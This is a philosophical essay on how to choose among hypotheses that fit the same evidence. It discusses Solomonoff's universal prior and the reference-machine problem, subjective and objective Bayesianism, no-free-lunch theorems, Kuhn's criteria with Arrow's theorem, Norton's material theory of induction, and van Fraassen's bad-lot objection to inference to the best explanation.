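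An agent can't treat infinitely many separate hypotheses as equally probable, because any positive probability, repeated infinitely often, adds up to more than 1. Solomonoff's weights avoid this by shrinking fast enough as programs get longer, but they still give every program some probability. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as a compromise between Occam's razor and the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

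Another problem with Laplace's rule of succession is that its even prior gives no probability to the chance of a zero being exactly 100%. An agent that follows the rule grows more confident that the next digit will be a zero, but it never gives any probability to the hypothesis that all the digits will be zeros. In Solomonoff's scheme, that hypothesis has a positive prior, and each further zero can raise its probability.

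Equal priors also depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, which is the problem Weisberg hoped explanatory considerations could solve. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a prior based on program length depends much less on this division. It changes little as long as a short program can translate between the different descriptions of the possibilities.

These are advantages over equal priors, but they don't single out one machine or show that the prior leads to good predictions. Defenders rely on two theorems to show that it does. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) concludes from results of this kind that the problem of predicting sequences has a "universally optimal solution".

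### Two guarantees

Suppose that some process generates the digits, perhaps partly at random, and that an algorithm could calculate the probability the process gives to any string. The first theorem is that, with probability 1, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds whichever universal machine the agent uses, and the agent doesn't need to know which process it is facing.

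The theorem assumes that the process is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this assumption holds for every physical system we know of. But Sterkenburg argues that computability is about what we can calculate, and that there is little reason to think the same limit must apply to the world.

The other guarantee requires no assumption about where the digits come from. It compares the agent's log loss with that of rival predictors. If a predictor gives the digit that occurs a probability q, its loss on that digit is −log₂ q. This loss is near zero when q is near 1, one bit when q is 50%, and about 3.3 bits when q is 10%. Because the probabilities of successive digits multiply, a predictor that gives the whole string x a probability p(x) has a total loss of −log₂ p(x).

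Every hypothesis can serve as a predictor, and the agent's own predictions are a weighted mixture of them all. Let wᵢ be the initial weight of predictor i. The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

M(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(x) ≥ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

−log₂ M(x) − (−log₂ pᵢ(x)) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ

The first line holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The second follows by taking logarithms and rearranging. The agent's total loss therefore never exceeds that of predictor i by more than −log₂ wᵢ, however long the string becomes.

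In the example, "always zeros" has a weight of at least 1/256, so the agent's total loss is at most 8 bits more than that predictor's. If the source prints only zeros, the predictor loses nothing, so the agent can give the correct digit a probability of 50% or less at most eight times. Because its total loss is limited, the agent's loss per digit must approach 0, and its confidence that the next digit is zero must approach 100%.

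If the source switches to ones after the tenth digit, the agent's preference for the shorter program increases its loss. With only the three hypotheses in the table, it gave the first 1 a probability of about 2%, so its loss on that digit is 5.7 bits. The digit refutes "always zeros" and raises the probability of "ten zeros, then ones" from 1.5% to 80%. The agent's total loss can never exceed that of a predictor using "ten zeros, then ones" by more than 14 bits.

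Solomonoff proved a similar bound for the convergence theorem in 1978. The agent's expected loss, added up over the whole future, exceeds that of the true process by at most −log₂ w, where w is the weight of that process. These results are strong for a method that starts with no information about the source, although no algorithm can carry out the method exactly.

### Whether simplicity does any work

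Sterkenburg's 2016 paper sets out an argument for Occam's razor that combines the prior and the theorems. Solomonoff's predictors are biased toward simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. If the argument worked, it would answer Voltaire's objection for at least one explanatory virtue, because it would connect simplicity to truth without assuming that the world is simple.

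Sterkenburg thinks it doesn't work because of a representation theorem, a proof that two different-looking definitions describe the same things, by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter himself. In Solomonoff's definition, we feed random bits to a universal machine. In the other, we take every hypothesis in Solomonoff's set, give each a positive weight by any computable rule, and mix their predictions, without using program length. Across all universal machines and all such weightings, the two definitions produce exactly the same class of predictors.

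Suppose a contrary agent swaps two weights in the example, giving "always zeros" a weight of 1/16,384 and "ten zeros, then ones" a weight of 1/256. After ten zeros, it strongly expects a one. The two-line proof still applies to this agent, because the proof only requires that the weights be positive. Its excess loss is at most 14 bits against "always zeros" and 8 bits against "ten zeros, then ones". It converges on the truth in every computable environment, just as the original agent does. The representation theorem implies that its prior is also a Solomonoff prior, based on a different universal machine.

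So the guarantees come from including every hypothesis. Stated in terms of mixtures, the argument for Occam's razor shows only that predictors that assume a certain kind of source are reliable if the source is of that kind. Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in". The same is true of a Bayesian mixture over any other countable set of hypotheses (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

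Even the link between length and probability is optional. Sterkenburg showed in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) that the random bits needn't come from a fair coin. If the coin produces a 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 35%, while an equally long program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion. Length no longer determines a program's weight, but considering every universal machine still gives the same class of predictors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) similarly reports that a prior spread over all the universal machines gives the same class, so averaging over the machines doesn't remove the choice of machine either.

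In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that an agent can make any prior look like a preference for simplicity. It only has to invent a code that gives short names to the hypotheses it finds probable, much as "always zerones" gave a short name to "ten zeros, then ones".

I think this objection succeeds in showing that these theorems give no reason to think simplicity is a good guide to the truth. It doesn't show that simplicity is a bad guide. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Sterkenburg himself defends Occam's razor with a separate argument from statistical learning theory. That argument treats a preference for simplicity as a means to an end and doesn't assume that the best hypothesis is simple.

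### What defenders can reply

One reply is to assert only what is true on every universal machine, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as the usual practice in algorithmic information theory. The practice is sound, and we can still say that on every machine, an agent that sees only zeros eventually becomes almost certain that the next digit will be a zero. But this may happen long after the tenth digit, and by this standard nobody can say whether "always zeros" is the better hypothesis now.

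A more ambitious reply is that the weights do matter, because they determine the size of the bounds, and a bound of eight bits is a better guarantee than one of fourteen. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same as those of the universal prior, or weaker. This is true up to a constant, but the same is true of the contrary agent's prior. Each agent's mixture contains the other's entire predictor as one of its hypotheses, so neither can lose more than a fixed number of bits to the other. Sterkenburg notes that such constants can be arbitrarily large, and the theory gives no basis for deciding which agent's constant matters.

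Defenders can get a weak form of Occam's razor from arithmetic alone. Since the priors can't add up to more than 1, at most a hundred hypotheses can have a prior of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a prior of one in a million or more. There are infinitely many programs, but only finitely many are shorter than any given length. So every agent has to give very low priors to nearly all long programs, whatever language it uses. But it can make exceptions, and "ten zeros, then ones" could be one of them.

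The past success of simple hypotheses also does not justify preferring them, because that argument is circular, as Hume argued. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) support Solomonoff's theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but they reject this defence of it and concede that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity.

Solomonoff was troubled for years by the dependence on the reference machine, but in his later work he accepted the choice of machine as a way for an agent to express what it already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues also stop looking for an absolute measure, and they build the agent's knowledge into the theory. They give the machine a second tape, which holds all the information available to the agent, and measure the length of programs that can look things up on it. For an agent with no library, the shortest description of *Hamlet* is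 nearly as long as the compressed play, but an agent that knows where to find a copy needs only the title. The prior therefore favours "accessibility" from the agent's position.

They illustrate this with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. An agent sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious rule is that every number stays the same, but

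x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it turns 0 into 9. The agent could have thought of the obvious rule after the first example. It had no practical way to pick out the other rule before it had seen all three, because the rule has the three examples written into it.

This explains well what seems wrong with many contrived hypotheses. The ten in "ten zeros, then ones" looks suspicious because the agent has just counted ten zeros. But the explanation doesn't cover every rival, because anyone could have proposed "a thousand zeros, then ones" before seeing any digits.

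Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a new version of the loss guarantee. A rival can beat the agent by at most the number of bits of information about the data that the rival's code contains beyond what the agent already has, plus a constant that depends on the underlying machine. For example, a predictor with next year's sports results written into it would win easily, but nobody can write one now. They also prove that a short program can't be expected to create much information of this kind, even with random bits.

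The guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well as any realistic competitor, but Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure its predictions will be accurate. Their ranking of hypotheses is objective in the sense that the machine and the stored information determine it. Two agents with different information may rank "always zeros" and its rivals differently, and the theory gives neither a reason to adopt the other's ranking.

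## The view that the choice rests on what the agent assumes beforehand

Subjective Bayesians accept that two agents can see the same ten zeros, rank "always zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones" in opposite orders, and both be rational. In their view, rationality requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change by Bayes' theorem when evidence comes in, but it doesn't determine which priors the agent should start with.

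The British philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this position in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage later developed it. Ramsey argued against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that logic fixes how strongly a body of evidence supports each conclusion. If Keynes was right, everyone who has seen ten zeros and knows nothing else should be equally confident of an eleventh. Ramsey replied that "there really do not seem to be any such things" as these logical relations. Sterkenburg calls the subjectivist position the "Bayesian establishment view" of induction.

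### What coherence requires

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the basic rules of probability. One argument for coherence is that breaking the rules can expose an agent to a sure loss, much as Peter's bonus did. Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, summarises another, based on accuracy.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 60% to both "the next digit is a zero" and "the next digit is a one". We can penalise each probability by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for the true statement and 0 for the other. The agent's total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever digit comes up. Giving each statement 50% would have reduced the total to 0.50, and the agent could have done this without knowing anything more about the source. For a wide class of such penalties, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower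 total penalty whatever happens, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

Coherence still allows very different expectations. Agent 1, who expects another zero, and Agent 2, who expects a one, are both coherent. So is an agent who is certain that the source is a fair coin and therefore will never learn anything from the digits. Subjectivists often add that differences in priors tend to matter less as evidence accumulates, but this doesn't determine what to expect after ten digits.

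### Induction as reasoning from premises

Colin Howson argued in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that this is a sufficient answer to Hume. He compared priors to the premises of a deductive argument, whose truth logic does not guarantee. "You must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out," he wrote, meaning that conclusions about the world require assumptions about the world.

Critics object that posteriors are only as good as the priors behind them, and hardly anyone thinks we can justify the priors from scratch. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) works out the best reply available to Howson, using ideas from Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that nobody can begin an inquiry by doubting everything. People have to start with the beliefs they already have, and they need to justify only how they change them. Bayes' theorem would then justify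 the change, even if nothing justifies the priors.

De Canson thinks this reply fails because updating by Bayes' theorem is conservative, meaning that the agent gives up whatever the evidence contradicts and keeps as much as it can of its earlier opinions. Updating this way makes sense only if those opinions deserve some respect. Agent 2 expects a one only because its priors favoured "ten zeros, then ones". If that preference was mere prejudice, it is hard to see why Agent 2 should expect a one now.

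The rule for updating has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an agent that has certain priors and sees certain evidence ought to adopt the posteriors that follow. Howson needs this reading because it specifies what the agent should conclude. On the weak reading, the agent only ought to avoid combining those priors and that evidence with any other posteriors, so Agent 2 could comply by rejecting its priors as silly. De Canson points out that some of the most popular arguments for updating, including one based on sure losses, support only the weak reading. The main argument for the strong reading shows that updating gives the most accurate results as judged by the agent's own priors, but this gives the agent no reason to update if those priors have no authority.

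The objection seems right, and Howson's own comparison with deduction supports it. Someone who believes A and that A implies B doesn't have to accept B, because they can give up A instead. If induction works the same way, Bayes' theorem can show Agent 2 that its opinions conflict, but it can't show that Agent 2 should expect a one. De Canson concludes that Bayesians must either find grounds for the priors or stop presenting the updating rule as a solution to Hume's problem.

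### No free lunch

Researchers in machine learning have reached a related conclusion by counting. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first no-free-lunch theorems, which compare learning algorithms across every situation they could face. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is always tasty or never tasty, and the learner has to work out which kinds are tasty.

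Suppose the learner has tried all four cold kinds and the hot kind that is dull and odourless, and none was tasty. The three remaining hot kinds could turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. A learner who extends the pattern predicts that none of the three will be tasty, while a contrarian predicts that all of them will be.

| Which of the three untried kinds are tasty | Errors by the pattern-follower | Errors by the contrarian |
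|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Only the first | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second | 1 | 2 |
| Only the third | 1 | 2 |
| The first and second | 2 | 1 |
| The first and third | 2 | 1 |
| The second and third | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12 out of 24** | **12 out of 24** |

Any other learner would do equally well. Whatever it predicts about a particular kind of bowl is right in four of the eight cases and wrong in the other four. If we give all eight cases the same weight, every learner has an average error rate of one half, so the five tastings have not helped.

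Wolpert took results like this to mean that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. Giving every case the same weight amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decides the taste of each kind of bowl, and nobody can learn about one coin toss from another. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls people who adopt such an even prior "strongly biased", because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

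Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers uneven weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, fairly, that even weights need justifying too. They also question whether it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to whole learning situations.

A weaker result holds without averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. If all three remaining kinds are tasty, for example, the pattern-follower gets everything wrong and the contrarian gets everything right. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, which leads it to prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well, and no bias suits every situation.

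### Justification relative to a model

It doesn't follow that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms require the user to supply a model as well as data. In the simplest case, the model is a list of rules for the algorithm to choose from.

Suppose the user assumes that at most one of the three features affects the taste. The model then contains eight rules: "always tasty", "never tasty", and six others such as "tasty only when hot" and "tasty only when dull". The five tastings refute every rule except "never tasty", so the algorithm predicts that the remaining bowls won't be tasty either. This prediction is correct if the model is correct. But if the user had also allowed the rule "hot bowls are tasty unless they are dull and odourless", two rules would have fit the tastings, and they give opposite predictions for all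 three of the remaining kinds of bowl.

Real data are usually noisier than this, and often no rule fits them perfectly. A common method, empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the examples seen so far. If the model contains m rules and the algorithm sees n examples, its expected error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

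√(ln m / 2n)

This is about 6 percentage points with a thousand rules and a thousand examples, and only about 8 with a million rules and the same examples. An algorithm that chose the rule with the most errors would approach the worst rule in the model at the same rate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the usual method is better justified than its opposite, whichever model the user supplies.

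This guarantee doesn't require the user to believe that any rule in the model is true. If all the rules are poor, the algorithm will still do nearly as well as the best of them, though that may not be much use. The guarantee does require the examples to be independent draws from a source that stays the same. "Ten zeros, then ones" describes a source that changes, so the guarantee can't rule it out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the method relies on this assumption, and that any attempt to justify the user's model leads back to the ordinary problem of induction.

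### Shared criteria, different weights

Scientists largely agree on what makes a theory good. In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five standard criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (how well a theory leads to new findings). He thought these provide a shared basis for choosing theories, but argued that two scientists who accept all five can still choose differently without either being irrational.

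One reason for this view is that the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus's astronomy needed less mathematical apparatus than Ptolemy's to explain the broad features of planetary motion, but calculating a planet's position took just as much work. Whether it was simpler depends on what kind of simplicity one means. The criteria also conflict. Ptolemy's theory agreed with the physics of the time and Copernicus's did not, so an astronomer had to decide how much that mattered.

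Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, imagines the grades that an astronomer might have given the two theories around 1600.

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

Boyer-Kassem combines the grades by majority judgment, a method that compares the middle grade of each theory. Here both middle grades are "good", and the method breaks the tie in favour of the theory whose other grades are closer together, so Ptolemy wins. If simplicity counts double, the astronomer's opinion of each theory on each criterion stays the same, but each theory now has four grades. Copernicus's middle two are "very good" and "good", while Ptolemy's are "good" and "fair", so Copernicus wins.

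### Whether any rule can combine the criteria

Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks whether there is any acceptable way. He treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories from best to worst, and applies a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951.

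A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose that three criteria rank three theories like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Going with the majority therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In Okasha's version, a rule for combining the criteria should meet four conditions:

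- It gives an overall ranking of the theories, however the criteria happen to rank them.
- If every criterion favours A over B, the rule does too.
- Its verdict on A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two theories.
- No single criterion always overrides the others.

When there are at least three theories, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four conditions.

One response is to drop a condition. A strict empiricist might let fit with the data override everything else, but Okasha replies that data usually contain random errors, and fitting those errors too doesn't make a theory better. Michael Morreau instead attacks the first condition. He argues that if one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been otherwise, so a rule needn't handle the reverse ranking. Boyer-Kassem answers that scientists would still want one rule they could use for many different sets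 of theories, which is a sensible reason to keep the condition.

The main way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that Arrow's problem arises largely because rankings contain so little information. They show that one theory is simpler than another, but not by how much, or whether the gain is worth a given loss of accuracy. Bayes' theorem uses more information. Suppose that theory A has a prior of 50% and a likelihood of 10%, while B has a prior of 20% and a likelihood of 40%. Multiplying gives 5% for A and 8% for B, so B is more probable. If B's likelihood were only 20%, its product would be 4% and A would be more probable. A has the higher prior and B the higher likelihood in both cases, so a rule that used only the rankings could not distinguish the two cases.

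This removes the threat that no rational rule exists, at least where suitable measurements are available. Okasha doubts that anyone can measure fruitfulness so finely. Boyer-Kassem's grades are less demanding, because they need only a common scale from bad to excellent. But richer information allows many different rules, and Okasha concedes that this may lead back to Kuhn's problem. Bayes' theorem specifies how to combine a prior with a likelihood, but not how much a theory's simplicity should add to its prior. Two scientists who weigh simplicity differently can therefore both follow the theorem and still disagree.

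### Priors from symmetry

Objective Bayesians accept the rules of coherence but think that an agent's information also determines its priors, or at least narrows them down a lot. The oldest way to do this is with equal priors, under what philosophers call the principle of indifference. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes generalised it in the 1950s. His rule is to choose, from all the probabilities that fit what the agent knows, the set with the greatest entropy:

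H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. An agent who knows nothing about a die gives each face a probability of one sixth. If the agent knows only that the average roll is 4.5, rather than the usual 3.5, maximizing entropy gives probabilities that rise from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six. Everyone with the same information gets the same answer, provided they start from the same list of possibilities.

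In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The answer depends on which possibilities we list as equally probable.

| What is equally probable | When the chord is longer | Probability |
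|---|---|---|
| Every position on the circle for each end of the chord | The second end falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the centre, up to the radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every position inside the circle for the chord's midpoint | The midpoint falls in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each of these treats the possibilities even-handedly, but they can't all be right.

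Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem does have a single answer. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer shouldn't change if we shrink the circle or move it slightly. The only answer that passes this test is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague also threw broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the lengths of the chords fitted his solution.

This answer is convincing for straws thrown from a distance. But if someone picks the chord's two ends by spinning a pointer twice, the probability is one third, and Bertrand didn't specify how to draw the chord. Jaynes's symmetries are reasonable when an agent knows something about the process, or is willing to assume it, but they don't turn complete ignorance into a prior.

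The digits raise the same difficulty. If an agent considers all 2,048 possible strings of eleven digits equally probable, then after ten zeros the probability of another zero is still 50%. The agent could instead assign equal probability to each possible number of zeros, from none to eleven, and divide that probability equally among the arrangements with that number. "Eleven zeros" then has a prior of 1/12, while "ten zeros, then a one" has a prior of 1/132, because it is one of eleven arrangements with a single one. The odds after ten zeros are 11 to 1, so the probability of another zero is 11/12, the same as Laplace's rule gives.

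The uniform prior over strings and Laplace's prior are both symmetrical, but only Laplace's allows the agent to learn. If the agent has no other information, maximising entropy over the strings selects the uniform prior. It is reasonable to prefer Laplace's division because it permits learning, but this assumes that past digits are relevant to future ones. The Solomonoff prior avoids an even division, but it depends on a reference machine.

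### Local facts instead of universal rules

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton gives up the search for a universal rule or prior. In his view, each inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject matter. Chemists can infer from a few samples that all bismuth melts at the same temperature, but they can't infer the same about wax. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of an element such as bismuth generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

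Norton treats simplicity the same way. He doesn't believe in a general principle that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he calls considerations of simplicity "surrogates for background facts". One of his examples is a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that the bus keeps cycling through these exact times fits the data better than the hypothesis that it arrives at roughly 12:00. But most people would prefer the second, because they know that buses are subject to random delays.

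Statisticians can sometimes calculate how much allowance to make for this kind of accidental fit. The Akaike information criterion, named after the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, gives a model the score

log L − d

where L is the likelihood of the model's best-fitting hypothesis and d is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −50, and a more flexible curve with six has −48. The curve fits better, but the line has the higher score, −52 against −54.

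Norton points out that this penalty, though it looks like a reward for simplicity, follows from assumptions about how the data arise, chiefly that the true source is among the hypotheses in the model and that there are plenty of data. None of these assumptions is that nature is simple. The formula therefore can't be applied to the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy, which didn't depend on random errors in the data.

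In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of the same book, Norton also objects to Kuhn's description of the criteria for choosing theories as "values". People can choose their values as they please, and two people with opposite values can agree to differ, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. On Norton's theory, then, whether the ten zeros are a reason to expect an eleventh depends on their source. If they come from a keyboard with a jammed key, they are a reason, and an agent who expects a one has made a mistake. If the agent knows nothing about the source, the theory gives it no basis for preferring either hypothesis.

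Norton's theory makes good induction independent of the agent's opinions, but the agent still has to find out what the facts are. Chemists learned that samples of an element share their properties by generalising from earlier samples, and on this theory that generalisation needed further facts to support it. We can ask how anyone knew those further facts, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape this regress.

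The regress may still be an improvement on Hume's circle. Sober argued in 1988 that Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that every induction needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The second doesn't follow from the first. Okasha has suggested that a series of specific assumptions is less troubling than a single enormous one that nobody could test. A chemist can at least check whether a sample is pure bismuth, and scientists usually question each other's conclusions by challenging specific assumptions of this kind.

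Norton answers that the facts of a mature science support each other, like the stones of an arch, so none of them has to come first. This is a fair picture of how chemistry works, but mutual support isn't enough. People who believed that emeralds, grass and copper salts were all grue could also cite each belief in support of the others, and every observation made before the chosen date would fit their beliefs as well as ours. Norton can correctly say that their inferences are bad because their background beliefs are false, but before that date neither side could show that the other's beliefs were false without relying on the beliefs in dispute.

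## The view that the choice is only as good as the set of hypotheses considered

Explanatory virtues, priors and Kuhn's five criteria are all ways of ranking hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. If none of those hypotheses is true, even a perfect ranking will still put a false one first. Solomonoff avoided this problem, at least for computable sources, by including every program in his hypothesis set. But no algorithm can carry out his method exactly, and a real agent compares only a few hypotheses.

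In 1989 van Fraassen turned this into an objection to inference to the best explanation (IBE). He argued that although people present IBE as a rule for forming beliefs on the evidence alone, it can only select among the hypotheses people have proposed, so the one it selects may be "the best of a bad lot".

### The bad lot objection

Believing a hypothesis requires thinking it more likely to be true than not. So a person who judges one hypothesis to be the best of those available must also think that the truth is probably among them before believing it, and comparing the hypotheses with each other can't show that.

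Suppose an agent compares several incompatible hypotheses and concludes that, if one of them is true, there is an 80% chance that it is H. Let c be the chance that the set contains the truth. Then

P(H) = 0.8 × c

and H is more likely than not only if c is greater than 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The threshold falls as H's share rises, but never below one half.

| Share of the leading hypothesis within the set | Chance that the set contains the truth must exceed |
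|---|---|
| 55% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 52.6% |
| 100% (the agent has refuted every rival) | 50% |

IBE shares this problem with Bayesian reasoning that gives no probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explanations considered so far is true. After ten zeros, Agent 1 gave "always zeros" a probability of 89.2%, but only because it assumed that one of its three hypotheses was true. If Agent 1 thought there was only an even chance of that, the figure would be 44.6%.

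One defence of IBE is that people are naturally good at thinking of the right hypotheses, perhaps because evolution has fitted their minds to the world. Van Fraassen replies that natural selection favours traits that worked in the past and doesn't prepare a species for new tasks. Moths in industrial England became darker because the pale ones were easier prey, not because moths had begun to produce more dark offspring. Alvin Plantinga suggested instead that God made people able to find the truth. Van Fraassen answers that a God who equipped people to tell love from lust need not have equipped them to speculate about quarks.

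Another defence is that scientists can't wait for a complete list of hypotheses and have to choose from the ones they have. Van Fraassen accepts that they must act on such a choice, but not that they must believe the theory they choose. In an example he borrows from William James, a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open, and a fall or exposure would almost certainly kill her. She jumps, but this doesn't show that she expects to get across. Likewise, a scientist may spend a career on the best available theory without much confidence that it is true.

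Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the set of hypotheses considered than inside it. Ladyman, Douven, Horsten and van Fraassen (1997) reply in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that he doesn't have to, because defenders of IBE must give reasons for thinking that the truth is inside. This seems right, since an agent with no idea of c, the probability that the set contains the truth, knows only that P(H) is no higher than the probability of H given that the set contains the truth.

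### Lipton's two replies

Lipton thought the objection could be defeated outright. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017), Dellsén examines Lipton's arguments using an example from Weisberg. Someone comes home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and the valuables gone, and infers a break-in.

Lipton's first idea was to compare a hypothesis with its denial. Either there was a break-in or there wasn't, so a set containing these two hypotheses must include the truth. If the agent can rank "break-in" above "no break-in", the problem of a bad lot doesn't arise.

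Dellsén points out that "no break-in" doesn't explain anything. It only rules out one explanation of the broken lock. "Break-in" therefore wins automatically, as would any explanation compared only with its own denial. "A bear got in" would also be chosen over "no bear got in," although a bear and a burglar can't each be the full explanation.

Lipton foresaw this and proposed comparing the hypotheses indirectly. If a more specific hypothesis, such as "break-in at three o'clock", ranks above "no break-in", then "break-in" must too, because it can't be less probable than a more detailed version of itself. But as Dellsén says, an agent who can't compare "break-in" with "no break-in" is no better able to compare "break-in at three o'clock" with "no break-in".

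The same reasoning works in reverse. If some rival ranks above H, then so does the denial of H, since the rival entails it. This inference is sound but doesn't help here. Dellsén imagines a detective who worries that her chief suspect is only the best of a bad lot. She can use Lipton's method to judge that suspect only if she finds a likelier one, and then she has the same worry about the new suspect. She could try to estimate the probability of the evidence if there was no break-in, but that depends on everything else that might have happened, including things she hasn't thought of.

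Lipton's second argument is that van Fraassen's position is inconsistent. Van Fraassen grants, for the sake of argument, that scientists are good at ranking the theories they consider. Lipton argues that scientists need roughly true background theories to rank well, because false ones would distort the ranking. Those background theories were once new proposals, so scientists who rank well must also be good at thinking of true theories.

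Dellsén replies that "ranking well" can mean ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, which scientists can do even if their background theories are badly wrong, because evidence can be misleading. It can also mean ranking theories by how close they are to the truth, but nobody should grant that scientists can do that. In the early twentieth century, for example, the evidence favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, so geologists who ranked drift lower were right about which theory the evidence supported but wrong about which was closer to the truth.

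A defender of Lipton could say that evidence usually points towards the truth, so the two kinds of ranking usually agree. That may well be true, but van Fraassen never granted it, and it is part of what his opponents need to show.

### Blaming a rule for its inputs

In 2014 Jonah Schupbach argued that critics who raise this objection fault IBE for failing to do something no form of inference can do. A valid deduction from false premises can also lead to a false conclusion, and nobody thinks this discredits deduction. On his view, IBE does its job if it preserves the quality of what people put into it.

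Dellsén answers with a case in which the premises are true. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these. The inference therefore has two true premises, that these things happened and that the prank explains them best among the hypotheses considered. But its conclusion is very improbable, because there is almost certainly a mouse. Valid deduction, by contrast, never leads from true premises to an improbable conclusion.

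Schupbach sometimes suggests judging IBE only in cases where the set contains a true hypothesis. Dellsén notes that, by that standard, it would also be good reasoning to trust the latest claim of a source whose every earlier claim has proved false, since if any of its claims is true, it must be the latest. We could instead repair the inference by adding a premise that the set contains the truth, but the agent would then need a reason to believe that premise, which is what van Fraassen was asking for.

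Some philosophers would change the rule. Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that the best explanation must also be good enough, though according to Dellsén nobody has worked out what counts as good enough. Dellsén would weaken the conclusion, so that an agent adopts the best available explanation only as a working hypothesis to guide further research. This version avoids the objection, because an agent can do no better than start from the best idea it has.

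Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, wants to keep more than that. He distinguishes an ideal reasoner, who knows every possible explanation, from an actual one, who knows only those that people have formulated. He argues that it would be unfair to hold actual reasoners to the ideal standard, so they may rationally accept the most likely known explanation, provisionally. But that explanation can still have a probability well below one half. Physicists, for example, may have good reason to work on string theory without having enough evidence to believe it.

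### Davey's reformulation

Davey, who gives the string theory example in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, thinks that a better statement of IBE escapes the objection. He begins with an agent who shares a flat with two roommates, α and β, and is on bad terms with α. One morning the agent finds the kitchen in a terrible state and immediately thinks that α did it. The agent is so angry that β doesn't come to mind.

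The hypothesis about α is plausible enough, and the agent has thought of no rival to it. A rule to infer the best plausible explanation one has thought of would therefore allow the agent to blame α. But the agent isn't justified in blaming α, since a moment's calm thought would show that β is just as likely. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses wouldn't help, because an angry person could come up with seven and still overlook the obvious one.

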